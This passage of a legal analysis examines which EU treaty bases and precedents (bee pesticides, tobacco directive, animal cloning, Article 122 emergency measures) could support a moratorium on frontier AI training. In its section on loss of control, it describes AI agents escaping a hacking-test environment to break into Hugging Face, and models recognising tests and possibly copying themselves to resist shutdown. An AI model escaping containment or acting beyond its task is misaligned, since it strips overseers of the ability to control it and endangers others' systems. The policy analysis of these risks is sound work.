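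In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance treated it as exceptional for the EU institutions to act without a scientific opinion on the particular product. It also assessed the ban in light of the information available when the Council adopted it. The drafters of a moratorium should therefore ask the AI Act's panel of independent scientific experts for an opinion. If the panel saw no immediate danger, the legislature could still act, but it would have to answer the panel's reasoning.

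### Bees, and why BASF won where Bayer lost

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. The restrictions covered around 100 crops, including maize and oilseed rape, with some exceptions, including for greenhouses. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found high acute risks to bees from dust during sowing and from residues in nectar and pollen. It had also listed many gaps in the data. Two manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, challenged the restrictions, but the General Court dismissed their actions in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018).

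Bayer appealed to the European Court of Justice and lost (*Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission*, 2021). It had argued that the Commission acted too quickly, before EFSA had a complete assessment. The Court held that an exhaustive assessment cannot be required where the precautionary principle applies, because scientific uncertainty is the reason for applying it. The Commission also does not have to wait for ongoing studies to finish. It needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the approval criteria. The producer then had to show that they did.

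Bayer bore that burden because EU law requires approval for pesticides before they are sold, and the applicant must show that its substance qualifies. The AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models, so a developer would not automatically bear the same burden. A licensing law could place it on the developer, but under a general moratorium the legislature would have to justify the ban.

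After the judgment, a Bayer spokesperson complained that it seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021). This fairly describes how easily the Commission may open a review, but overstates its freedom to impose restrictions, since it had specific findings of high risk before it restricted anything.

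On the day it dismissed Bayer's action and upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, the General Court annulled most of the restrictions on a fourth insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by its manufacturer, BASF, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced. According to New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions*, the Court found that the Commission had "breached the precautionary principle" by not comparing the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing.

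The Commission did little more in Bayer's case. It had an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible commissioner, with an annex summarising an industry study on how a ban would affect jobs, the economy and the environment. It also mentioned that Parliament was about to discuss the subject and that environmental groups wanted a total ban. Bayer dismissed this as a four-bullet summary. The General Court found it sufficient because the 2000 communication prescribes no format and precise figures are usually impossible when the science is uncertain. So an authority apparently has to produce some assessment, but a few paragraphs can be enough.

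The 2021 judgment leaves some doubt about how far the BASF ruling applies. The Court of Justice noted that the pesticide regulation prescribes a risk assessment. It rejected Bayer's complaint "even assuming" that the Commission also had to analyse the effects of acting and not acting, so it did not decide whether that separate duty exists.

In these cases, the Commission was applying a law. Parliament and the Council have more freedom, as the firearms case also showed, because an impact assessment doesn't bind them. BASF's victory is therefore a more serious warning for a stop power, under which the Commission would issue the orders, than for a moratorium written into the law itself. Before suspending Aubrac's training run near Lyon, the Commission should at least record what it expects the suspension to achieve, what might happen without it, and what each would cost.

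### E-cigarettes under Article 114

*Pillbox 38* is the closest precedent on precaution because it concerned a law based on Article 114, the 2014 tobacco directive. Besides the menthol an, the directive contained rules on e-cigarettes. It limited the nicotine in their liquid to 20 mg per millilitre, banned most advertising for them, and required sellers to notify national authorities six months before launching a product. Pillbox, which sold e-cigarettes under the name Totally Wicked, argued that they were much safer than tobacco and might help smokers quit.

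The evidence on e-cigarettes was divided. A World Health Organization report identified risks from inhaling nicotine and toxic substances, but left open whether e-cigarettes led young people to smoke or helped smokers to stop. The European Court of Justice held that the legislature had to take account of the precautionary principle in these circumstances, and that the directive did not manifestly exceed its discretion.

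The Court based the market aim on differences between national laws, not on precaution. It pointed out that some member states treated e-cigarettes as medicines, others prohibited them, and others had no rules, so growing trade was likely to meet obstacles. Precaution then helped to justify strict common rules. A sales ban on frontier models could be defended in the same way, provided that it first met the market condition.

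The directive was much milder than a moratorium, and the Court repeatedly relied on that mildness. It stressed that notification was less onerous than prior authorisation. It accepted the nicotine limit partly because companies could still sell stronger liquids that met the rules for medicines or medical devices. *Pillbox 38* therefore supports acting on divided evidence, but it does not settle whether such evidence would justify banning every new product in a class.

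The standard of review would help a moratorium more than the facts would. Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, to be the least onerous of those that would work, and to cause no harm out of proportion to that aim. But where a law involves political choices and complex assessments, the Court intervenes only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". *Breaking through the foul and ugly mists of vapours* describes the Court as "rather lenient" in reviewing the use of Article 114 for tobacco laws, apart from the 2000 annulment. The Court has been no stricter in reviewing whether those laws are proportionate.

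### Is loss of control more than a hypothesis?

The evidence for a moratorium would have to connect something scientists have observed to the harm the law is meant to prevent. The obvious starting point is the July break-in at Hugging Face and the three intrusions that Anthropic then found in its own test runs. These incidents show that models can leave an environment built to contain them and attack real targets without permission.

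They do not establish loss of control in the stronger sense, where an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can regain control of it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so attacking computers was part of their task. A sceptic could call the episode a serious failure of laboratory security and recommend better isolation. Defenders of a moratorium would reply that the agents went beyond the task's boundaries and that a more capable model might be harder to stop.

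The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports both sides. Published in February, before the break-in, it found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. But it also found that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

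The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make probably the strongest case against basing drastic measures on this danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful AI will spread through society slowly and that people can keep control of it by familiar means, such as monitoring, audits and computer security. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own, as especially speculative. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may develop the technology, partly because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies.

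The July incidents weaken any claim that models cannot get out of test environments, but much of the argument holds. Someone can accept that an agent broke into Hugging Face and still doubt that such agents will one day overcome every human attempt to stop them.

The bee judgment suggests how a court might deal with this gap. Bayer objected that the Commission had evidence of harm to individual bees, while the law protected colonies. The Court answered that everyone accepted a correlation between harm to individual bees and harm to colonies. Scientists disagreed only about how many bees had to die before the colony was in danger, and the Commission could act without knowing that number.

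In Bayer's case, nobody disputed the link between harm to individual bees and the loss of the colony. Defenders of a moratorium would like to draw a similar link between the AI incidents and a lasting loss of control, but experts like Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it. The file therefore needs evidence about that link. Experiments might show, for example, that more capable models more often get past controls that stop weaker ones, or that they can copy themselves to other machines and keep running after an order to shut down. Evidence that the developers fear loss of control would help less, because their opinions are not experimental results and may serve a commercial interest.

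On the present evidence, loss of control probably passes the *Pfizer* test, but only narrowly. The mechanism is specific, the incidents provide some support for part of it, and scientists disagree about the later steps but do not dismiss all of them. The threat of large-scale hacking passes more easily, because models have already broken into real systems. A careful legislature would build its case on escapes and cyberattacks and present a lasting loss of control as the most severe possible result. It would also publish the best arguments against its assessment and explain why it rejected them.

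Passing that test would not justify every threshold. Developers have been selling models estimated to have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training since 2023. Aubrac's planned model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would resemble those older models more than the latest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the worrying test results come from models trained with 50 times as much computation, they are weak evidence about Aubrac's.

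Under the bee judgment, the Commission could restrict spraying the insecticides on leaves, which EFSA had not assessed, if it could "reasonably assume" a similar risk. The General Court accepted that assumption for one route, through soil and roots, but rejected it for another because the studies were too weak. A moratorium could likewise cover models that have not yet been trained if tests on earlier ones gave good reason to expect similar dangers. That reasoning would support a threshold near the level of the models that caused the July incidents, but probably not one at 10²⁵.

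### A licence, a test or a pause

An opponent would next argue that a milder rule would work. Under mandatory evaluation, Aubrac could train its model but would have to let independent assessors test it at intervals and stop if the results crossed an agreed limit. Suppose its 35-day run stopped twice, for two days each time. Its 10,000 reserved chips cost €480,000 a day, so the delay would cost

4 × €480,000 = €1.92 million,

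or about 11% of the €16.8 million run, plus the assessors' fees. Compared with losing the model altogether for a year, this is a small burden. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so the EU can hardly claim that testing is impossible.

A licence would go further, since Aubrac could not start until an authority had approved its plans for security, testing and shutting the model down. If Aubrac applied before reserving its chips, the delay might do it little harm. The authority could also treat Aubrac's modest run differently from one a hundred times larger.

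The best answer to both alternatives comes from *Pillbox 38*. Pillbox had proposed common technical standards for e-cigarettes in place of notification, and the Court replied that the legislature did not yet have enough data to write them. A licence or test also needs a standard for passing. If a model can recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, a good result may not show that it is safe. The authority would then have to refuse every application or approve some without knowing whether the models were safe. A pause would give researchers time to develop a better test.

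The Court has accepted a similar arrangement for fuel. In 2009, under the predecessor of Article 114, the EU limited MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, "pending the development" of a method for testing its risks. The limit fell from 6 to 2 mg of manganese per litre in 2014, and the Commission had to assess the risks and report back. In 2010 the Court upheld the limits in *Afton Chemical* (C-343/09), partly on precautionary grounds, although scientists disagreed about the danger. The EU did not ban MMT completely, but the same structure would suit a pause in AI training.

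A moratorium along these lines might last twelve months and require the Commission to order the missing tests at the start. Independent scientists would report after nine months. The ban would end at twelve months unless Parliament and the Council voted to extend it, so inaction could not prolong it. The law could also let a developer apply for an exemption if it found a convincing way to show that its model was safe, much as sellers of strong nicotine liquids could use the procedure for medicines.

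A twelve-month pause would be easier to defend than an indefinite one, but the EU would have to make a real attempt to reduce the uncertainty during it. If the EU funded no research in that time, opponents could fairly ask what another twelve months would achieve. They could also ask why the evidence justified stopping every run above the threshold when a power to stop individual runs, used on the conditions set out earlier, would reach the dangerous ones. Defenders would have to answer that regulators might recognise a dangerous run only after the model had acquired the dangerous ability.

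### Research, business and property

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a similar test based on developers' rights. Under Article 52(1), a law that limits a Charter right must leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest, and be necessary and proportionate. A moratorium would limit at least three Charter rights.

Companies invoke the freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16, more often than any other right, and it is one of the easier rights for the EU to limit. In *Pillbox 38* the Court found that the advertising ban interfered with this freedom but left its essence intact, because companies could still make and sell e-cigarettes. Aubrac could still make and sell smaller AI models, and older ones if the law exempted them. A company that existed only to build frontier models would have a stronger complaint. Even so, the Court has upheld bans on entire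 products, such as snus, and a twelve-month limit would help show that the company could return to its business.

Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Under a moratorium, Aubrac would keep its chips, data and existing models and could use them for anything the law still allowed. Aubrac would lose the profit it hoped to make from the new model, but the Court does not treat an expected share of the market as property. According to Bozzini and Stokes, the General Court also rejected the property and business-freedom claims in Bayer's case, where the companies already had products on sale. An order to delete a finished model would be much harsher and might require compensation.

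Freedom of research, in Article 13 of the Charter, may be the most awkward right for a moratorium. Under the Charter, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", although Article 52(1) allows proportionate limits. In 2020 the Court found that Hungary had breached Article 13 by imposing conditions on foreign universities that the Central European University could not meet. That case concerned how an institution could teach and organise itself, and did not settle whether an AI company could claim the same freedom for a commercial training run.

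A university wanting to study how large models deceive their users would have a stronger claim than Aubrac. The research might reduce the risk the moratorium was meant to address, and a ban would prevent that research if the deception appeared only in models above the threshold. The exemption for non-commercial research suggested earlier would weaken the university's claim. Strict security conditions to prevent leaks might burden researchers but would still allow the experiment.

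None of these rights seems likely to defeat a short sales ban that passed the proportionality test. Ó Cathaoir notes that the Court rejected every Charter claim the companies brought against the 2014 tobacco directive, and that its rulings treated business freedom and proportionality largely as one question. A training ban is less certain to survive, because the Court has little experience weighing a ban on making something against the freedom of research.

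### Would a European pause reduce the risk?

Most leading developers train outside the EU, so opponents could argue that a European moratorium would have large costs and almost no effect on the danger. This argument is partly about suitability, since a measure that cannot contribute to its aim is disproportionate, however good the aim.

The objection is strongest against a training-only ban. If developers around the world planned 20 runs above the threshold in a year, one of them in Europe, the ban could stop at most 5%. If that developer moved its run to Texas, the ban would stop none, and the move might increase the danger a little if the new site had weaker security or less supervision. In *Pillbox 38* the Court rejected age limits as an alternative to rules on cross-border sales partly because buyers could easily get round them. An opponent could use the same reasoning against a ban that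 a developer could avoid by renting chips abroad.

A sales ban reduces foreign developers' income, so its effect depends on how much they need European customers. Suppose Redmesa's run also costs €16.8 million and the company expects the model to earn €25 million after other expenses, including €5 million from the EU. Without European sales it would still earn €20 million, so it would go ahead. If it expected only €20 million in total, losing the same €5 million would leave it €1.8 million short of the training cost, and it might cancel the run. A sales ban would therefore discourage some runs, but the largest developers, which expect very large revenues elsewhere or want the model for their own research, would probably continue.

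The law does not require a measure to solve the whole problem, as the judgment on export cigarettes showed. The legislature could state a narrower aim for a sales ban, such as keeping untested frontier models out of European hospitals, banks and public services. The ban would clearly serve that aim, whatever Redmesa did in Texas.

But the more limited aim also protects people less. A model that escaped in Texas could attack a hospital in Lyon even if Redmesa had never sold it in Europe. If the preamble cited that danger, a court would have to assess how much a European sales ban reduced it, and might find that the reduction was slight. If the preamble cited only the danger of European customers using unsafe models, the ban would be easier to defend as suitable, but mandatory testing before sale would also look like a more adequate alternative.

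The legislature could strengthen its case by making the moratorium depend on action elsewhere. For instance, the moratorium might start only once countries hosting most of the world's frontier training had adopted similar limits, and lapse if they withdrew them. European developers would then bear the burden only when others shared it. The moratorium would be more likely to reduce the risk, but governments outside the EU would determine when it started. Until then, the EU would have to rely on testing and emergency orders.

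## Article 352 and the animal cloning proposals: acting by unanimity

A training-only ban is hard to base on Article 114 because no member state limits frontier training, and none appears about to. The European Commission had a similar problem in 2013 with food from cloned animals. It wanted to keep the food off the market but found no differing national laws to harmonise, so it proposed a ban under Article 352 TFEU, a reserve power that requires unanimity in the Council.

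### What Article 352 requires

Article 352 lets the EU act when action within the policies defined by the treaties is necessary to attain one of their objectives, and the treaties "have not provided the necessary powers" (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Only the Commission can make the proposal. Parliament must consent, so it can accept or reject the text but not amend it. The Council must be unanimous, though a government that abstains does not block the vote.

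Article 352 cannot be used for every EU objective. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union begins with peace, the EU's values and "the well-being of its peoples", and a law against losing control of AI would easily fit under well-being. But Declaration 41, which the governments attached to the Lisbon Treaty, rules out using Article 352 only for the aims in that opening. The law must pursue an objective from the rest of Article 3, such as the internal market or the area of freedom, security and justice. The Court may use the declaration to interpret the treaty rules, although the declaration is not itself a treaty rule.

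The action must also fall within a policy the EU already has. The AI Act helps meet this condition because it made regulating frontier models part of internal market policy. Article 352(4) excludes foreign policy, so if the preamble said that a European ban was meant to bring the United States and China into negotiations, opponents would have another ground for challenging it.

The Commission must also alert national parliaments, which can object on subsidiarity grounds but have no veto.

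### Fields closed to harmonisation

Article 352(3) forbids harmonisation "in cases where the Treaties exclude such harmonisation". A training-only ban would give all 27 member states the same rule, which is harmonisation in the ordinary sense, so it has to stay out of fields where the Treaties exclude harmonisation.

Human health is one of the areas in which the Treaties exclude harmonisation, under Article 168(5). The Court upheld the later tobacco laws despite that exclusion because they also served the internal market. A law under Article 352 could not count on the same defence, since its supporters would have chosen that article because they could not show the market link that Article 114 requires. The risk of breaching the exclusion would be greatest if the preamble focused on engineered pandemics. A law about hacking and loss of control would also protect lives, but that alone would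 not make it a health measure, just as building regulations are not treated as health law.

The treaty's title on research does not exclude harmonisation, except in its article on space. But Article 4(3) limits the EU's research power to protect the member states' own research programmes, so drafters should avoid claiming a research objective.

Civil protection may be more awkward. Under Article 196 the EU can support member states in preventing "natural or man-made disasters" but cannot harmonise their laws, and a runaway model that shut down hospitals would surely be a man-made disaster. Article 196 is probably better read as concerning rescue services and emergency planning. It did not stop the EU from adopting common rules, under the environment article, to prevent major accidents at chemical plants. An opponent would still have a respectable argument that Article 196 applies.

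### Why the Commission split the cloning rules

A laboratory clones a cow by moving the nucleus of one of the cow's cells into an egg whose nucleus has been removed, then implanting the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no difference in safety between meat and milk from clones and those from other animals. But many surrogates miscarried or had difficult births, and many clones died young. The success rate was 6 to 15% for cattle and about 6% for pigs.

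Parliament and the Council tried to include rules on cloning in a reform of the law on novel foods, but their talks collapsed in March 2011. On 18 December 2013 the Commission made two separate proposals on cloning.

| | Cloning and live clones | Food from clones |
|---|---|---|
| What it would have suspended | Cloning farm animals in the EU, and selling clones and cloned embryos | Selling food from clones, including imports |
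| Legal basis | Article 43(2), on agriculture | Article 352 |
| Vote in the Council | Qualified majority | Unanimity |
| Parliament's role | Could amend the text | Could only accept or reject it |
| Stated aim | Uniform production conditions for farmers, and animal welfare | Consumers' concerns about animal welfare |

In *Cloning of animals of the bovine, porcine, ovine, caprine and equine species* (2013), the European Commission interpreted the agricultural policy aim of developing farm production rationally as a reason to give all farmers the same production conditions. This was a sufficient basis for proposing a ban on a production method. The proposal exempted research, medicines and the preservation of rare breeds. It also did not restrict semen from clones, because breeders said they needed access to it to stay competitive.

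It was harder to find a legal basis for the food ban. The European Commission's *Directive on the placing on the market of food from animal clones* (2013) explains that the treaty's article on consumers refers to Article 114, which can be used only where national laws differ or are likely to. The Commission had sent every member state a questionnaire and detected "no current or likely divergence". During the failed talks, governments had said they would welcome EU measures, but they had not said what they would do without them.

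This reasoning is a problem even for supporters of a sales ban on frontier models, and opponents would certainly quote it. The food proposal was itself a sales ban, and the Commission thought Article 114 could not support it, even though the Commission normally has every reason to prefer majority voting. Supporters could answer that the food was safe, so the Commission could not rely on the safety concerns that Article 114(3) recognises. They could also point to the firearms judgment of 2019, which allowed the EU to tighten an existing market law after the obstacles to trade had gone. An existing law required approval for food from clones, so a Commission drafting the proposal today might try to amend that law instead.

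### What Parliament demanded, and how the files ended

Parliament rejected the division and voted on 8 September 2015 to turn the agriculture proposal into a single regulation that would also cover food and apply to all farmed species. Parliament's *Cloning of animals of the bovine, porcine, ovine, caprine and equine species* (2015) also lists a ban on importing clones' descendants, and semen and food from clones or their descendants, with systems to trace them. Parliament wanted the prohibition to be permanent. The vote was 529 to 120, with 57 abstentions, according to Parliament's record.

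The Council of the European Union's *Cloning of animals of the bovine, porcine, ovine, caprine and equine species* (2015) summarises the debate before the vote, which was partly about legal bases. Commissioner Vytenis Andriukaitis argued that clones' descendants are conceived conventionally, so only ethical objections could justify restricting them. He said the treaties give no specific power to act on ethical concerns about cloning, so such restrictions would need a separate proposal under Article 352. Renate Sommer, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, replied that the case law supported Article 43 for the whole text.

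She had a point, because in 1988 the Court had accepted the agriculture article alone as the basis for a directive against growth hormones in livestock, even though the directive also served consumers. The Court annulled that directive, but on a procedural ground. Parliament also had an interest in the choice of legal basis, since under Article 352 it could not have amended the text.

The Council still had no common negotiating position in June 2015, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs say no to cloning of animals for food*. The European Commission (2020) listed both proposals for withdrawal in its 2020 work programme because the legislators had made no progress since 2015. It withdrew the food proposal on 29 September 2020, almost seven years after making it. Parltrack's *Placing on the market of food from animal clones* records no vote on that proposal in Parliament.

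The agriculture proposal needed only a majority and also failed, so unanimity alone does not explain the outcome. The proposed ban failed even though no EU farmer was cloning animals and the food industry said it had no interest in doing so. A ban on frontier AI training would have much richer opponents.

The treaty gave the EU power over farm production, so the ban on cloning farm animals could be adopted by majority, while the ban on selling food from clones needed unanimity. For AI, a ban on sales has a reasonable case under Article 114, which allows adoption by majority, but a ban on training might need unanimity.

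### Two judgments on the reserve power

The Court has ruled on the boundary between Articles 114 and 352 in a case about cooperatives. In July 2003 the Council created the European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives operating across the EU, using Article 308 of the EC Treaty, the predecessor of Article 352. Parliament had voted by 440 to 12 to use the predecessor of Article 114 instead, arguing that the regulation essentially harmonised national laws (European Parliament, *Statute for a European cooperative society*, 2003). It then sued the Council but asked the Court to keep the regulation in force until the Council could replace it.

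Parliament lost its case in May 2006 (C-436/03). The regulation left national cooperative laws, such as those of France and Italy, unchanged and added a European form of cooperative, which the Court described, in a passage Gros Verheyde quotes, as "superimposed on national forms". Adding a new form alongside national laws does not approximate those laws, so Article 352 can serve the internal market when the EU chooses a tool other than harmonisation.

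A training-only ban would not sit beside national law as the optional European cooperative form does, because Aubrac, the hypothetical developer near Lyon, could not opt out of it. The case for Article 352 would therefore have to follow the reasoning of the cloning proposal, that the law would harmonise national rules but without the obstacles to trade or distortions of competition that Article 114 requires. That reasoning seems sound, but no court has tested it because the cloning law never passed.

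The second limit comes from Opinion 2/94. In the 1990s the governments wanted to know whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council admitted that the treaty gave no specific power over human rights. But it argued, in the text published by Lexploria, that protecting them was a horizontal principle forming part of the Community's objectives, so the Community could use the reserve power to join.

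In March 1996 the Court held that the Community could not use the reserve power, now Article 352, to join the European Convention on Human Rights. That provision cannot extend the Community's powers beyond the treaty's overall framework, and joining would have placed the Community inside a separate international system with its own court. A change of such constitutional significance required a treaty amendment.

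A twelve-month ban that used the existing institutions would be a much smaller step, because it would prohibit one industrial activity in a field where the EU already has a detailed law. A permanent European authority with the power to decide which technologies anyone may develop would look far more like a new competence, and Opinion 2/94 would be a serious obstacle to it.

### Would a training-only ban qualify?

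Supporters of a moratorium under Article 352 would first have to name a treaty objective that it serves. Security is the obvious candidate, but Article 3(2) TEU ties it to borders, asylum, immigration and crime. Crime would cover hacking but not an accidental loss of control over an AI system, and the TFEU excludes harmonisation in crime prevention anyway.

The internal market is probably a better objective to choose. Supporters could reuse the argument that an escaped model might disable payment systems and cloud services. That argument is weak under Article 114, but Article 352 requires only that action be necessary to attain the objective. Even so, the objective would seem like a pretext to judges, since people who want to stop frontier training are rarely thinking of payment systems.

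Article 352 is available only where the treaties have not "provided the necessary powers". In the dispute over cooperatives, the European Parliament's *Statute for a European cooperative society* (2003) cited the Court's rule that this reserve power can be used only where no other article allows the institutions to adopt "the measure in question". The test concerns the specific measure proposed, so even if Article 114 can support a sales ban, that does not by itself rule out using Article 352 for a training-only ban.

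It does affect whether the training-only ban is necessary. An opponent could say that a sales ban would also reach Redmesa in Texas, do more for safety and not need the reserve power. Supporters would have to point to what a sales ban misses, above all a model that Aubrac trains for its own use and never sells. If they could show that such models were a large part of the danger, they would have a respectable argument that the training-only ban is necessary.

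Article 352 is also unavailable for any law that Article 114 could support. Suppose the Council was about to adopt the ban under Article 352 when Denmark forbade its companies to train above 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, and other governments prepared different limits. Those national limits, which supporters would need in order to use Article 114, might distort competition enough to bring the EU ban within that article. The Council could then no longer use Article 352, and Parliament could sue to protect its right to amend the text.

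### The German statute

In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could ratify the Lisbon Treaty, but it had concerns about Article 352. The treaty extended the article's scope from the operation of the common market to almost every EU policy. The judges thought governments could use it to change the substance of the EU treaties without their parliaments' approval. They therefore required the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the two chambers of the German legislature, to approve each use.

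Germany wrote this into its Responsibility for Integration Act the same year. The German minister in the Council may vote for a measure under Article 352, or abstain, only after a federal statute approving that measure has entered into force. Without such a statute, the minister must vote against the measure. The rule on abstention matters because an abstention would let the measure pass.

Germany has passed such statutes for modest measures, such as a multi-year work plan for the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. A training ban would face more opposition. Opponents might also argue that the ban would change the German constitution in substance and so need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2020 the Constitutional Court voided the statute approving the Unified Patent Court because the Bundestag had passed it without that majority. A temporary ban under an existing treaty article probably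 does not need it, but the dispute alone could take months, and the Bundestag would have to legislate again for each extension.

### One veto against a firmer footing

Unanimity is harder to reach than it sounds. If each of 27 governments had a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25.

At 99% each, it is about 0.76. Governments bargain and influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how small doubts add up.

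A government can also use its veto to weaken a measure without blocking it. For example, one hoping to host a planned gigafactory could agree on condition that the threshold rose to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would allow Aubrac's run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to go ahead. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, which proposes reviving Article 352 for digital law, concedes that governments may use their vetoes this way. It still regards unanimity as a source of legitimacy, as Jääskinen did in the short-selling case. That seems fair for a law as drastic as a training ban, because a majority could not impose it on a country that never gave the EU such a power.

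Lifting or extending the ban would also require unanimity. A single government could therefore keep a ban with no expiry date in place after the other 26 wanted to lift it, or block the extension of a ban that expired after twelve months. An expiry date is the safer choice, since a temporary ban is easier to justify as proportionate, but supporters should expect to get only the first twelve months.

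If one government blocked the measure, nine or more others could ask to legislate among themselves through a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Even if that is possible under Article 352, it is poorly suited to a training ban. Enhanced cooperation must not distort competition between member states, and Aubrac could move its training run to a country outside the group.

Using Article 352 would at least let the EU avoid the genuine-object test, which a training-only ban would probably fail. A unanimous vote also makes an early lawsuit by a government unlikely, although a government may challenge even a law it voted for. Parliament could still sue, as it did over cooperatives, and Aubrac could still challenge the ban through a French court. The arguments would concern the objective, necessity and the closed fields, on which there is little case law. Article 352 is a stronger legal basis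 for the ban than Article 114, but mainly because Article 114 is so weak.

Supporters who want to ban both sales and training could copy the Commission's cloning package and propose two laws. The sales ban would need a majority under Article 114, and the training ban would need unanimity under Article 352. A veto would block only the training ban, provided that the sales ban could operate without it and that Parliament agreed this time to keep the two laws separate.

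## Emergency powers, an international agreement and treaty amendment

If a government blocked a training ban under Article 352, a ban might still be possible by other means. The Council could use the emergency clause in Article 122 TFEU to act within weeks. The EU could join an international agreement to pause training, or the member states could amend the treaties, which would take years.

### Emergency measures without Parliament

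Article 122(1) lets the Council decide, in a spirit of solidarity between member states, on "the measures appropriate to the economic situation". The treaty gives the example of severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The Commission proposes a measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, without Parliament's involvement.

*Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, traces Article 122 to the 1957 Treaty of Rome. A measure adopted under the article is not a legislative act in the treaty's sense, but it ranks no lower than ordinary EU laws. The AI Act's exclusion of research and development would therefore not invalidate a Council regulation that suspended training. Aubrac, the hypothetical developer near Lyon, could challenge such a regulation in the General Court on the same terms as it could challenge an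 order stopping a whole class of runs.

In 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies, the Council adopted five energy regulations under Article 122. The first set a voluntary target for member states to cut gas use by 15% and allowed the Council to make it compulsory. The Commission proposed it on 20 July and the Council adopted it on 5 August. Another regulation capped many electricity producers' revenues at €180 per megawatt-hour and required fossil-fuel companies to pay a contribution from their surplus profits. The Council has already used Article 122 to bind private companies, and in a way that Article 114 could hardly have supported, because it excludes tax measures.

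In May 2025 the Council used Article 122 again for SAFE (Security Action for Europe), which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence. Parliament sued in August (C-560/25). According to a note by the Council's lawyers, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2025), Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy, which belongs under Article 173 TFEU, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of Article 122. Parliament asked the Court to keep SAFE's effects in the meantime (European Parliament, *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*), so it was contesting the procedure more than the loans.

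No judgment in the SAFE case had appeared by early December 2026. An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles predicts that the Court will uphold the regulation, but expresses concern that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

The Council's Regulation 2025/2600 of 12 December 2025 is closer to a moratorium because it bans transfers of Russian central bank assets. About €210 billion of these assets are held in the EU, mostly at the Belgian depository Euroclear. Sanctions had already frozen them, but every EU government had to agree to renew the sanctions every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have blocked renewal, as The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* explains.

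The Council presented the new ban as an economic measure. The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* quotes a passage stating that the ban lasts as long as giving Russia resources for the war "poses, or threatens to pose, serious economic difficulties" in the EU and the risk of further serious deterioration persists.

On 27 February 2026, the Bank of Russia asked the General Court to annul the regulation. It invokes property rights and access to justice, and also argues that sanctions under Article 215 require unanimity, which the Council bypassed by using a majority vote, according to Μυράτ, in *Η κεντρική τράπεζα της Ρωσίας μήνυσε την ΕΕ για δέσμευση περιουσιακών στοιχείων*. In October the court let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join the case, as РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026)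 reported. A government outvoted on a training ban would make nearly the same complaint, arguing that the ban required unanimity under Article 352.

### Is a dangerous training run an economic difficulty?

A large training run usually helps the economy in the short term, since it uses data centre capacity and pays people. Supporters of a moratorium worry about harm the model might do later, which Article 122 covers only if it counts as part of the "economic situation".

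The Council's lawyers would be cautious. In a 2020 opinion that Mańko quotes, they said that measures under Article 122(1) must be "economic in nature" and that the clause is meant for emergencies. They treated the treaty's example of severe supply difficulties as a guide to how serious the situation must be. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, would also allow measures that are not economic in themselves but "produce significant economic consequences".

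A training ban would have economic consequences, if only because Aubrac would lose money. That can't be enough to bring it under Article 122, since nearly every ban costs someone money and the article would then cover them all. The broader reading of the article makes more sense if it requires the ban to prevent or reduce economic harm.

Much would then depend on what had already happened. If a model escaped during training and disabled card payments in six member states for a week, shops would lose sales and some businesses would need emergency credit. The Council could reasonably suspend similar runs until investigators knew how the model got out. The July break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it did no known damage to the European economy on that scale. A forecast that the next model might do much worse would be a weak basis for an emergency economic measure.

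Defenders could answer that the asset regulation also deals with a threatened harm, namely that Russia would recover the money, use it to keep fighting, and so prolong the war's damage to Europe. But the war had already disrupted trade and raised energy prices, so the Council was predicting more of a harm Europe had experienced. For a training run, it would have to predict both the harm and how the model would cause it. If the General Court accepts the Council's reasoning about the Russian assets, a moratorium would gain some support, though probably only after an AI system had caused widespread economic damage.

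Article 122 also refers to solidarity. In the gas emergency, countries with secure supplies used less so that others had enough. Under a training ban, countries with large data centres would give up business to protect everyone, which might count as solidarity, although they would be protecting themselves too.

A real electricity shortage would give the Council an easier argument, but for a different measure. If each of Aubrac's 10,000 chips drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run would need

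10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW.

The Council could require data centres to cut consumption at peak hours, much as it told member states to reduce peak electricity use in 2022. It could not fairly limit frontier training without also limiting an aluminium smelter with the same electricity demand, and the limit would have to end when supply recovered.

### How long could an emergency measure last?

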